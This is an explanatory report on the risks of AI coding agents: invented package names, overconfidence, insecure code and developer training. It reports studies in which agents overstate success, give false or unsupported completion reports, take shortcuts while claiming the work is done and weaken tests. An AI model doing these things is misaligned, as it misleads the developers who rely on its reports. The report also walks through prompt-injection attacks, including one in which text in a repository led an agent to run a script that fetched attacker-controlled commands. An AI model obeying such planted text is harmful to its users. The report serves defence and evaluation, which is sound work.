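The download count may not be evidence of real users. Aikido's *npx confusion unclaimed package names* puts downloads by automated systems at 60 to 100 per version. Even a high count wouldn't prove that a package has real users, since Lanyado's empty package had one too.

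The developer could also ask a different model whether the package is real, but the registry's dates are better evidence. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, so a second model will often give a different answer. However, all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names.

In this case, the developer should refuse the package and check whether the well-known PDF library can do the job. A six-year-old package with regular releases from the same maintainers would be a much better choice. The age of the version also matters, because the Cline release showed that a trusted publisher can lose control of a token.

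### What software can check automatically

A minimum-age rule, like the two-day wait that would have kept out Cline's malicious release, works even if the agent doesn't check the package. But a seven-day rule would still have allowed the 12-day-old package in the example. A package with an invented name may get so few downloads that nobody examines it for months, so an attacker can wait until it is old enough to pass. A team can also require a person to approve any package that is new to the project, and set a much longer minimum age for the package itself than for a new release.

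Lockfile review can enforce that approval. The lockfile also lists a new dependency's own dependencies, which the manifest omits. An automated check can block a merge whenever an unfamiliar package name appears in the lockfile.

The extra work should be manageable. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new dependency. A quarter of those gave no version, so the package manager chooses one.

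But a lockfile review usually happens after the agent has installed the package on the developer's machine, where its code may already have run. The review protects colleagues and later builds, but protecting the first machine requires a check before installation. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents that set up projects from hostile instructions. The models installed malicious packages without comment but recognised them when asked. A short security prompt, combined with a program that checked names, sources and versions before any installation, closed most of that gap. Zhu and colleagues found that written security rules alone did little, so the program is probably safer to rely on than the prompt.

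An agent can write a dependency straight into a file, so checking only install commands will miss some dependencies. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks the manifest as the agent writes it and blocks outdated versions. A team that also requires versions to reach a minimum age can satisfy both rules by choosing the newest version that has passed the waiting period.

None of these package checks would stop someone from following an agent's advice to download a ZIP file from GitHub. To guard against that, an organisation needs an allowlist that covers programs too, or a sandbox for trying new tools.

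## What an agent's confidence says about its work

The command to install an invented package looks like the command to install a real one. A coding agent's account of its work can mislead in the same way, because it reads smoothly whether or not the work is sound. After adding a file-upload feature to a website, an agent might make any of these four statements.

| Statement | What it is | How to check it |
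|---|---|---|
| "This cleanly resolves the issue." | A confident tone | Ask for a specific result, because the tone gives nothing to check |
| "I'm 90% sure this works." | A stated probability | Compare many such estimates with what happened |
| "All 33 tests pass." | A claim about an event | Read the command log or run the tests again |
| "The upload code is safe." | A safety verdict | Try the attacks it should withstand, though no single test can confirm it |

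Developers can easily check a test result by running the suite again. The agent's stated probability is much harder to check, and it means little until someone has counted how often the agent was right. The agent's security verdict is also much harder to check, because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens over many tasks. If it gives each of many patches (sets of code changes) an 80% chance of working, about 80% of them should work. An overconfident agent's patches work less often than it predicts.

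Imagine an agent that writes 100 patches and gives each one of two probabilities.

| Stated chance of working | Patches | Patches that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 50 | 10 |

On average, the agent gave its patches a 75% chance of working, but only 35 of the 100 worked, so it was overconfident by 40 percentage points. Its estimates were still somewhat informative, because patches in the first group were two and a half times as likely to work as those in the second.

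This second quality is called discrimination, and researchers often measure it with a score called AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen working patch a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The agent in the example scores (25 × 40 + ½ × (25 × 25 + 10 × 40)) / (35 × 65), or about 0.66.

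Calibrated estimates are not much use unless they also distinguish good patches from bad ones. An agent that gave every patch a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated here, but a developer couldn't use its estimates to choose between two patches.

### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' confidence with their actual success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real projects. Three models wrote the patches. A fresh agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reading the finished patch, or after reading the patch with instructions to look for bugs.

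| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far too high, and the estimates carried only a little information about which work was good. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 across the three models and three methods, and most of the reported uncertainty ranges include 0.5, which is equivalent to a coin toss. Reading the finished patch seemed to make the agents slightly worse at telling good work from bad, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

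Telling the agent to find bugs brought its estimates closer to reality, at roughly twice the cost. With GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so it didn't help a developer choose between them. With Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates for bad patches more, although that result is also uncertain.

Agreement between the models did not mean they were right either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

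The agents making the estimates could read files but not run tests, so an agent that can run the code may judge it better. Newer versions of all three models now exist. But *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that an agent given the same task several times repeatedly produced the same wrong fix, much as models repeat invented package names.

A model's confidence can also be measured internally, as the probability it assigns to each token it writes. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that for CodeLlama, an older model, this probability averaged 0.962 in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. The difference is statistically significant but far too small for a developer to act on.

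### When an agent reports that the work is done

Developers see completion reports far more often than probabilities. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only after that that its code was discarding every command it was supposed to run, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had no evidence that its change worked when it said the tables would exist.

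Most false reports were of this sort. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a disputed claim.

The 37% figure includes claims that went beyond the evidence but may still have been true, so it isn't the share of agents that lied or failed. Experiments that test for something closer to cheating find less of it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most of them never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. In the same tests, when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with it every time without mentioning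 the contradiction. Claude Code never did.

An agent's log sometimes already contains a warning that its work is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed requests. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output showed that a test had failed the last time the agent ran it, and the same test later failed in the official grading. A developer who searched the log for failed tests would have found these cases without reading any code.

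Unnoticed errors do more harm in long projects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten agents build features in stages, each agent adding to its own earlier code without being told whether the earlier stages had passed. After failing a stage, the agents missed the error 94.9% of the time. They got the next stage's new behaviour right 22.6% of the time after a failure, compared with 70.2% after a success. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features. A developer who checks the work after each stage can catch an error before the agent builds on it.

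Software can do part of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log of what the agent did. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they gave it the log and asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. The detector may do less well on other teams' sessions, since its designers also labelled the reports they tested it on. It also checks only whether the report matches the log, so it would not flag a truthful report that every test passed, even if the tests were poor.

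### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

A bank asks an agent to let customers withdraw up to $500 a day. The agent misreads this as a limit on each withdrawal. It writes code that refuses a $501 withdrawal and a test that checks for the refusal, and the test passes. A customer can still withdraw $300 twice in one day, but the agent never tests for that because it misread the rule.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two things that should check each other fail for the same reason. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misreading, as it might from that agent's code, explanation or tests. Even then, two agents running on the same model may share some blind spots. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) adds that when a model writes tests after faulty code, that code is part of the text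 it works from, so the tests may treat the fault as correct behaviour.

An agent's own checks can miss its mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) looked at 249 failed attempts at engineering calculations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own check shared an error or an untested assumption. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an experiment with agents that write tests as they code, most of the failed programs had passed the agent's tests.

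Real use can reveal problems that such tests miss. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent's version of make, a standard tool for building software. The agent's version passed every test the agent had written, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add and debug.

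Agents can write useful tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared agents' tests with people's across more than 200,000 files. The agents' tests checked results about as strictly and covered more unusual inputs, such as zero or empty values, but were more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next. These tests are worth keeping because they can catch a later change that breaks something, but they can't show that the agent understood the request. Asking for more tests may not help, since *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which prompting agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to how many tasks they solved.

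OWASP warns about agents that delete or weaken failing tests, but it is harder to measure how often this happens. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by four agents for signs of tampering. The agents had edited test files in 445 of the steps, as the task required. None had marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's code passed the edited tests while failing the original ones, but the study confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of completion. On this evidence, exaggeration is the more common problem, but one set of tasks can't show that tampering is rare everywhere. A team can guard against tampering with little extra work by running the original test files as well as the agent's edited copies.

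Tests that a person wrote beforehand don't depend on the agent's reading of the request. In the bank's case, someone who knew the rule would probably have tested two withdrawals on the same day.

### Working code that fails security tests

People trusted AI-written code too much even before coding agents existed. In a user study by Neil Perry and colleagues, first published in 2022, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That assistant was far weaker than current agents, so the study is better evidence of how people judge code written with AI than of how secure such code is today.

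More recent benchmarks score function and security separately. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests that human programmers had once implemented with a security flaw. Each request describes only what the feature should do. Hidden tests check whether the feature works and whether it avoids the old flaw. The security company Endor Labs runs a public ranking, the Agent Security League, based on an extended version of SusVibes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced LSCBench, a separate set of 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities.

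| Benchmark and date | Agent | Works | Works and passes the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent Security League, March 2026 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Agent Security League, March 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% |
| Agent Security League, September 2026 | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
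| LSCBench, October 2026 | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25.1% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |

Haynes (2026) reports the September result in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. It is a clear improvement on the spring result, but more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still failed the security tests. Scores on these benchmarks can also be too high. Compagna (2026), also of Endor Labs, found that some agents had remembered the published fix or seen traces of it in the workspace, and the company had to re-evaluate their results.

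These percentages show that whether a feature works is a poor indication of whether it is secure. They don't show how much everyday agent-written code is vulnerable, because the researchers deliberately chose features that are easy to get wrong. They also don't show that agents are worse than people. Human programmers had written a vulnerable version of every SusVibes feature, so by the same measure their success rate on those versions was zero.

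An example from LSCBench shows how an agent's own tests can miss security flaws. Kimi K3 had to write code that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It compiled the code, wrote tests, found and fixed a bug with damaged archives, and ended with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a function that lets a file's author choose what kinds of objects the program creates. Two other models used the safe version of the same function.

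Asking an agent for secure code can help considerably. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to each task that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score for code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 15 to 17 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one. Zhao and colleagues had found much smaller gains with Claude 4 Sonnet, even when they named the type of flaw to avoid. But their ordinary prompt already included a general security reminder, so they measured only the added effect of more detailed advice.

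The reminder did little to prevent flaws that depend on a policy. Across the six models in the main test, 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure when the flaw involved memory safety, where the right check is usually close to the code the agent is writing, compared with 0.7% when the flaw exposed information the program should have withheld. An agent can't work out who is allowed to see a customer's address unless that rule is in the request or the project, so the developer has to write it down.

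Existing code also affects what an agent writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. On average, the agents wrote secure code 35.4% less often when the similar code was insecure. When later asked to review their flawed work, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so it is worth asking for a separate review. But the researchers requested reviews only of code they knew was vulnerable, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code.

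### Safety verdicts that rest on an attacker's text

A developer may ask an agent whether a stranger's code is safe to use. The agent has to read the code to answer, and the stranger may have included text in it meant to influence that answer.

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published a demonstration of this problem. They had agents assess an untrusted open-source project, a use that vendors often advertise. Text in the project led the agents to run malicious code on the user's machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack worked against Claude Code with three Claude models and against Codex with GPT-5.5.

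Once the model has read an attacker's text, a reassuring verdict is worth very little, and so is a high stated probability.

The institute concludes that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and that no change to the models can fix this. One demonstration can't establish that, because it shows only that the attack is possible, not how often it would succeed. A sandbox would limit the damage but wouldn't make the agent's verdict more reliable. The institute also advises against using agents that read untrusted data to inform security-critical decisions, and that advice applies even when the agent can't run anything.

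Researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, showed that an agent's verdict can be wrong even if it finds nothing suspicious in the files. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (June 2026) describes how Claude Code, working with a project that looked clean, trusted an error message and ran a script that fetched a value from outside the repository. That value gave the attacker control of the machine. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the harmful part was "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated".

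The attacker could change the outside value at any time, and a review of the repository would not have revealed it. A developer could have noticed that the set-up script contacts an outside server and runs the reply as a command. If the agent could run such scripts without asking, only a technical control, such as a sandbox that blocks unfamiliar connections, would reliably have stopped the attack.

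When an agent reports that a project is safe, the developer can ask which files it read, which programs it ran and what those programs fetched. A report of a specific problem in a specific line is much more useful than a report that the project is safe, because someone can check the line.

### Whether checking everything removes the benefit

A reasonable objection is that an agent saves no time if a person has to check all its work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents can replace human review altogether. Part of its evidence is that, in about two years, the best agents went from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, an earlier collection of real bug reports, to solving over 70%.

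That progress is real, but SWE-bench tests whether a fix works, and the security benchmarks show that working code can still be insecure. Agents can do some of the reviewing. In LSCBench, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, whereas the best single model did so for 113. Wu and colleagues infer that a second model reviewing the first would catch more flaws. But no model succeeded on the other 252 tasks, so all six reviewing together might still miss many of the same flaws.

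Haynes calculates that Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each, but that human review for the same test would cost about $7,800, because someone has to read every patch to tell which are secure. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells tools for this kind of problem, but the arithmetic is fair if every patch needs the same careful reading.

Most patches don't need a long human review. Suppose a team's agents produce 100 changes a week. Reviewing each for 30 minutes would take 50 hours. But perhaps 70 of the changes could do little harm and need only two minutes each after automatic tests. If another 25 get 20 minutes each and the five most dangerous get 90 minutes each, the total is about 18 hours, and the most dangerous changes get three times as much attention as they would if every change got 30 minutes.

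### Checks graded by consequence

A team can set the level of checking by asking what would happen if the agent were wrong.

| If the work is wrong | Example | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loses a few minutes | A throwaway script run on sample data in a sandbox | Run it and look at the result |
| Users see a fault that the team can quickly undo | A change to a page's layout | Run the original tests and a security scanner, then read the list of changed files |
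| Someone could gain access, see private data or lose money | Login, payments, file uploads, or a new dependency | A named reviewer reads every change, and someone other than the agent writes tests, including attempts at misuse |
| Nobody can undo the damage | Deleting production data or publishing a release | The agent only prepares the work; a person rehearses it on a copy, confirms that a backup works and then carries it out |

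The grade has to depend on which files and permissions a change touches, not on how the agent describes it. An agent may call a change a "small clean-up" when it deletes a single line that checks whether the user has logged in. The grade also has to cover anything the agent ran while making the change, such as the script in issue 123.

The lighter checks let some faults through, and a team should accept that openly. If the faults in one type of change cause serious problems, the team can move that type to a stricter grade. If checking a piece of work properly would take longer than doing it, the developer may do better to write it alone or give the agent a smaller part.

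### Ranking work by confidence

An agent's stated confidence can help a team decide what to review first within a grade. The agent in the earlier example was badly overconfident, and 65 of its 100 patches were faulty. A reviewer with time to read 50 would still find 40 of the faulty ones by choosing the patches with the lowest confidence, compared with 32 or 33 by choosing at random.

But the 50 patches left unread would include 25 faulty ones, all rated 90% likely to work by the agent. The team should therefore never use the agent's confidence to skip the checks a patch's grade requires, or to move the patch to a lighter grade. If the agent has read text from strangers, the team shouldn't use its confidence even for ranking, because an attacker could get the agent to give a hostile change a high estimate and so send it to the back of the queue.

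An agent's low confidence in a patch is safer to act on than high confidence, because a reviewer who checks the patch early loses only a little time. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the high-confidence patches, or they won't learn how often those fail.

A team can measure its own agent's calibration by recording each estimate and its outcome, but this takes many cases. If 18 of 20 patches rated at 90% work, the true success rate could still be from about 70% to 97%. The record also applies only to one model and harness on one kind of work, so the team has to start counting again when it changes any of them.

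## What developers are taught and whether training works

Developers can learn about these attacks from written guides, a free one-hour course, a game and commercial labs. Most of the advice is sound, and some of it is specific enough that a developer could act on it the same day. But none of the publishers reports whether people worked more safely after reading the guide or taking the course.

### What the guides and courses cover

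OWASP's cheat sheet is the broadest, with 14 sections of dos and don'ts. Its best entries name something specific to check. They advise developers to be suspicious of a package less than 30 days old, ask why an agent removed a test, and notice when a test that used to check for an exact value now checks only that some value exists. Other entries are too vague to act on, such as the advice to give the agent as little context as possible. OWASP's is the only one of the four written guides that recommends comparing tool definitions with a saved copy, though few developers could do this without software to do it for them.

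Berkeley Lab's guide is much shorter, and a developer can follow most of it directly. It advises reading an MCP server's list of tools before enabling it, and checking servers that can run commands more closely than those that only search documents. It also matches the permission mode to the work, saying that developers should approve each edit to production code, may accept edits automatically in one folder for experiments, and should let an agent run unattended only in a sandbox. The guide recommends keeping each server's definition in version control to catch changes. This would reveal a new start command, as in the Cursor flaw, but not a new tool description from a remote server.

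Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, based on guidance from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, treats three controls as mandatory. The agent should have no outgoing network access by default, should not write outside the project's folder, and should never be able to edit its own configuration files. An administrator would have to set up most of this. The guide doesn't discuss the quality of the code the agent writes.

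*Balancing speed and safety*, which AWS wrote for security teams, sorts controls into those that give the same result every time, such as a scanner for leaked keys, those that rely on a model's judgement, and human review. Its advice is strongest on untrusted output, where it recommends having a different model review the code and writing down, before a bug fix, which behaviour must stay the same. Against injection, it recommends separating the agent that reads strangers' text from the agent that can act. This is good advice, but it is for whoever designs the system.

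The practical courses are more demanding. *A New Course on Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development* (Wheeler, 2025) introduces a free course from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that explains the lethal trifecta and invented package names, then covers how to limit an agent's access and review its changes. The slides for Wheeler's *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development (LFEL1012)* also cover extensions and known attacks on MCP servers. The course dates from October 2025, before Guan's attacks, the Cline release and Plugin4Shell.

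GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* presents the fourth season of its free Secure Code Game, which takes about two hours. Players try to talk a deliberately vulnerable agent into revealing a password file. The agent gains web access, MCP servers, skills and memory in later levels, and the last level has six agents working together. Practising attacks should help players recognise them, but the announcement doesn't describe any practice in configuring an agent safely.

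SecureFlag sells labs in which developers work through a realistic incident. Its *Agents, Skills, and MCP Integrations for Secure AI-Assisted Development* (2026) describes a lab on untrusted skills that run malicious commands. Its *OWASP MCP Top 10* (2026) describes one in which the learner investigates a compromised MCP tool, and its *Secure Coding With AI* (2026) describes others on indirect prompt injection and on reviewing AI-written code.

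| Source | Injected pull requests | Tools that change | Hostile extensions | Untrusted output | An action it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Yes | Yes | MCP servers and packages | Yes | Ask why the agent deleted a test |
| Berkeley Lab | Yes, through untrusted content in general | Only changes to saved settings | MCP servers and packages | Yes | Read a server's tool list before enabling it |
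| Dartmouth | Yes | Only changes to saved settings | Only by limiting the damage | No | Block outgoing network access |
| AWS | Yes, through untrusted content in general | No | MCP servers and packages | Yes | List what a bug fix must not change |
| Wheeler | Yes, through untrusted content in general | Not named in the outline | Yes | Yes | Limit what the agent can reach |
| GitHub | Web pages instead | Not stated | Skills and MCP servers | No | Attack a practice agent |
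| SecureFlag | Yes, through untrusted content in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test a skill in a controlled environment |

Tools that change get the least attention. None of the published descriptions mentions build caches, although the attacker probably reached Cline's publishing tokens through one. A maintainer who writes workflows would need to learn about caches elsewhere.

### No trial of training on coding agents

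No published trial appears to have compared what developers do after training on coding agents or prompt injection with what untrained developers do. GitHub says more than 10,000 developers have played its game across all seasons, but that measures popularity. SecureFlag says the skills it teaches transfer directly to daily work but gives no results. GitHub, SecureFlag and Wheeler also don't cite any trial of older kinds of secure-coding training that might serve as indirect evidence.

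The closest research on this question describes how developers behave. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them do security-related tasks with AI assistants. Only some had learned to program before these tools existed. The researchers report that the assistants produced plausible code with security gaps unless someone directed them otherwise. That is a reason to teach developers to state security requirements, but the study didn't include a course, so it can't show whether such teaching works.

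A useful test of security training has to record what developers do, not just ask whether they feel better prepared. In *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues cite interview research in which developers were confident that they could catch flaws in AI-written code, but did not catch them as well as they expected. A course could raise that confidence without improving anyone's reviews.

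### What a large phishing trial found

Phishing offers the best available comparison. In a phishing attack, an email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed data on 19,789 employees from an eight-month randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation.

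Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, and the hospital used ten different emails in all. Clicking the link counted as a failure. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Members of the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or interactive, with advice that was either general or specific to that email.

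Training had a small effect. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The study was large enough that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. On the vacation email, the trained groups did about as badly as the control group. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

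The headline of UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* is slightly too strong, because the training did prevent a few clicks, though far too few to protect the hospital.

This is partly because few employees took the training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, about a tenth of the staff in a typical simulation. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds.

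Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who saw one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit from finishing a static page, which is some evidence that the interactive material helped. But employees chose whether to finish the page the hospital had randomly assigned them, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

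The hospital also required a security course every year. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison wasn't randomised, and it couldn't detect a benefit that never faded. But earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappeared within four or five months, or in one case within a month, so if the course worked, employees who had just taken it should have done somewhat better.

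Ho and colleagues describe another field trial, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, in which the trained group did worse than the control group. In a smaller follow-up, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for anyone who failed again. Laboratory studies usually find larger benefits, perhaps because volunteers spend several minutes on material that busy employees close immediately. For the same reason, a developer course that seems effective in a classroom could be less effective at work.

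### How far phishing resembles prompt injection

Phishing and prompt injection both use text to get a person or an agent to act for a stranger. In phishing, the employee sees the email and decides whether to click, but an agent that reviews code in a CI workflow may read a hostile pull request and leak a key before any person has looked at the request. Learning to recognise suspicious text should therefore help even less with coding agents than it did with email, at least where the agent starts automatically.

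Unlike the hospital's staff, who can't rebuild their email system, developers can act on their training by changing their tools. A maintainer who learns about injection can remove a triage agent's shell access in a few minutes, and that protection stays in place after the maintainer has forgotten the course. The phishing trial tested whether people could keep making good decisions month after month, so it provides little evidence about training that gets people to change a setting once.

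The participants also differed from developers, who know more about software. That knowledge may help developers spot an attack, or it may make them overconfident. The trial tested the training that companies commonly buy. A well-designed workshop that everyone completes might work better, but that would need testing.

### How developers configure their agents

Approval fatigue is more like the hospital's problem, because people make the same kind of security decision again and again. Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August 2026 and a 93% rate earlier, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since careful people would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. Most paid testers approved the planted commands, which is better evidence that people weren't reading.

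Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that developers pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole task than to a stream of questions about single commands. However, they may be rejecting plans because they dislike the design, not because the plans are dangerous.

Many developers let their coding agents run commands without asking permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which gives nearly the same freedom. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those with a rule, so about a quarter or about half of users could have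 such a broad rule. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion but is weaker. UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) is based on 18,470 Claude configuration files collected from public GitHub repositories. These were local settings files, which developers normally keep out of a repository, so the people who published them may be less careful than most. UpGuard also counted files rather than developers, and one developer can have several.

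The guides describe the problem but don't quite solve it. Dartmouth warns that constant prompts teach developers to click without reading, but also says that developers should confirm every sensitive action, even one they have approved before. A team can follow both pieces of advice only if sensitive actions are rare. It would have to block most of them outright and let routine work run without prompts in a sandbox, so that developers notice the few prompts they get. AWS similarly says that sending every code change to a person for review leads to "consent fatigue".

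### An exercise with seeded pull requests

A team can test its own training with throwaway repositories that contain invented code and dummy secrets. The repositories have no connection to the company's real projects, and the agents in them can reach only the model's provider, using a key with a low spending limit.

Each developer reviews 20 pull requests. Six contain a harmless instruction to the agent, such as a request to include a particular word in its review. The organisers put some of these instructions in visible descriptions and others in hidden comments, instruction files or test set-up. The other 14 pull requests are clean, but some should contain an honest change to AGENTS.md or hidden text from a project template. Otherwise, developers could score well by reporting every pull request with an instruction file or an HTML comment, even though most such pull requests on GitHub are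 innocent.

The team then calculates four measures.

- **Detection rate:** the share of seeded pull requests that developers report.
- **False-alarm rate:** the share of clean pull requests that they report.
- **Time to report:** the median time from opening a seeded pull request to reporting it, with every missed one counted as slower than any report.
- **Retention after three months:** the training's effect on the detection rate after three months, divided by its effect immediately after the course.

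The median time to report should count the seeded pull requests that developers missed, because otherwise a group that reported only the most obvious attacks would look fast. If developers report fewer than half of the seeded pull requests, there is no median time, and the team should say so.

The phishing trial shows why the exercise needs a comparison group. If the second set of pull requests is easier than the first, everyone will seem to have improved. The organisers can randomly assign half of the developers to take the course now and the other half to take it after the last test. They should also prepare three sets of pull requests and vary the order in which developers receive them.

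Here are invented results for 20 developers, ten in each group. At each test, each group reviews 60 seeded pull requests and 140 clean ones.

| | Before the course | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded ones reported, trained group | 24 of 60 (40%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Seeded ones reported, comparison group | 24 of 60 (40%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
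| Clean ones reported, trained group | 7 of 140 (5%) | 14 of 140 (10%) | 14 of 140 (10%) |
| Clean ones reported, comparison group | 7 of 140 (5%) | 7 of 140 (5%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Median time to report, trained group | None | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |

The trained group's detection rate rose by 35 points, but the comparison group also improved by 5 points, perhaps from practice. The training's effect just after the course was therefore 75 − 45 = 30 points. Three months later it was 60 − 45 = 15 points, so retention was 15 / 30, or 50%.

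Ten developers per group are too few to be sure of this. Even if every review were independent, the effect after three months could plausibly be from about −3 to 33 points. The uncertainty is larger than that because the six reviews by each developer tend to be similar. Several teams could run the same exercise and combine their results.

The course also doubled the false-alarm rate, from 5% to 10%. That rate would be a bigger problem in real projects than in the exercise, where 45 of the trained group's 59 reports just after the course were correct. Attacks are much rarer in real projects, and even in a repository with one attack in 1,800 items, these reviewers would raise about 180 false alarms for every attack. The team should find out which clean pull requests caused the false alarms and change the course if, for example, it has taught people to distrust every instruction file.

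Six minutes is fast for a person, but an agent in a CI workflow can leak a key in one or two. The organisers should also run an agent on each seeded pull request, using the developer's own settings, and record whether the dummy secret leaks. A developer who missed all six instructions but had restricted the agent's access may have protected the project better than one who reported all six after the secret had leaked.

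Everyone in the first group should complete the course, including people who did well on the first test. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of employees avoided seven simulated emails and clicked on the eighth. The hospital assured staff that their results would not affect their employment. A team should give its developers the same assurance, because those who fear blame have a reason to hide a mistake.

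### Spotting attacks or relying on defaults

Security specialists disagree about how much effort to put into training developers. Some would teach them to recognise attacks, while others would give everyone a sandbox and safe default settings so that developers have fewer security decisions to make.

One argument for secure defaults is that a sandbox applies the same limits to the thousandth command as to the first, even for a developer who skipped the training. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode let through. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few prompts.

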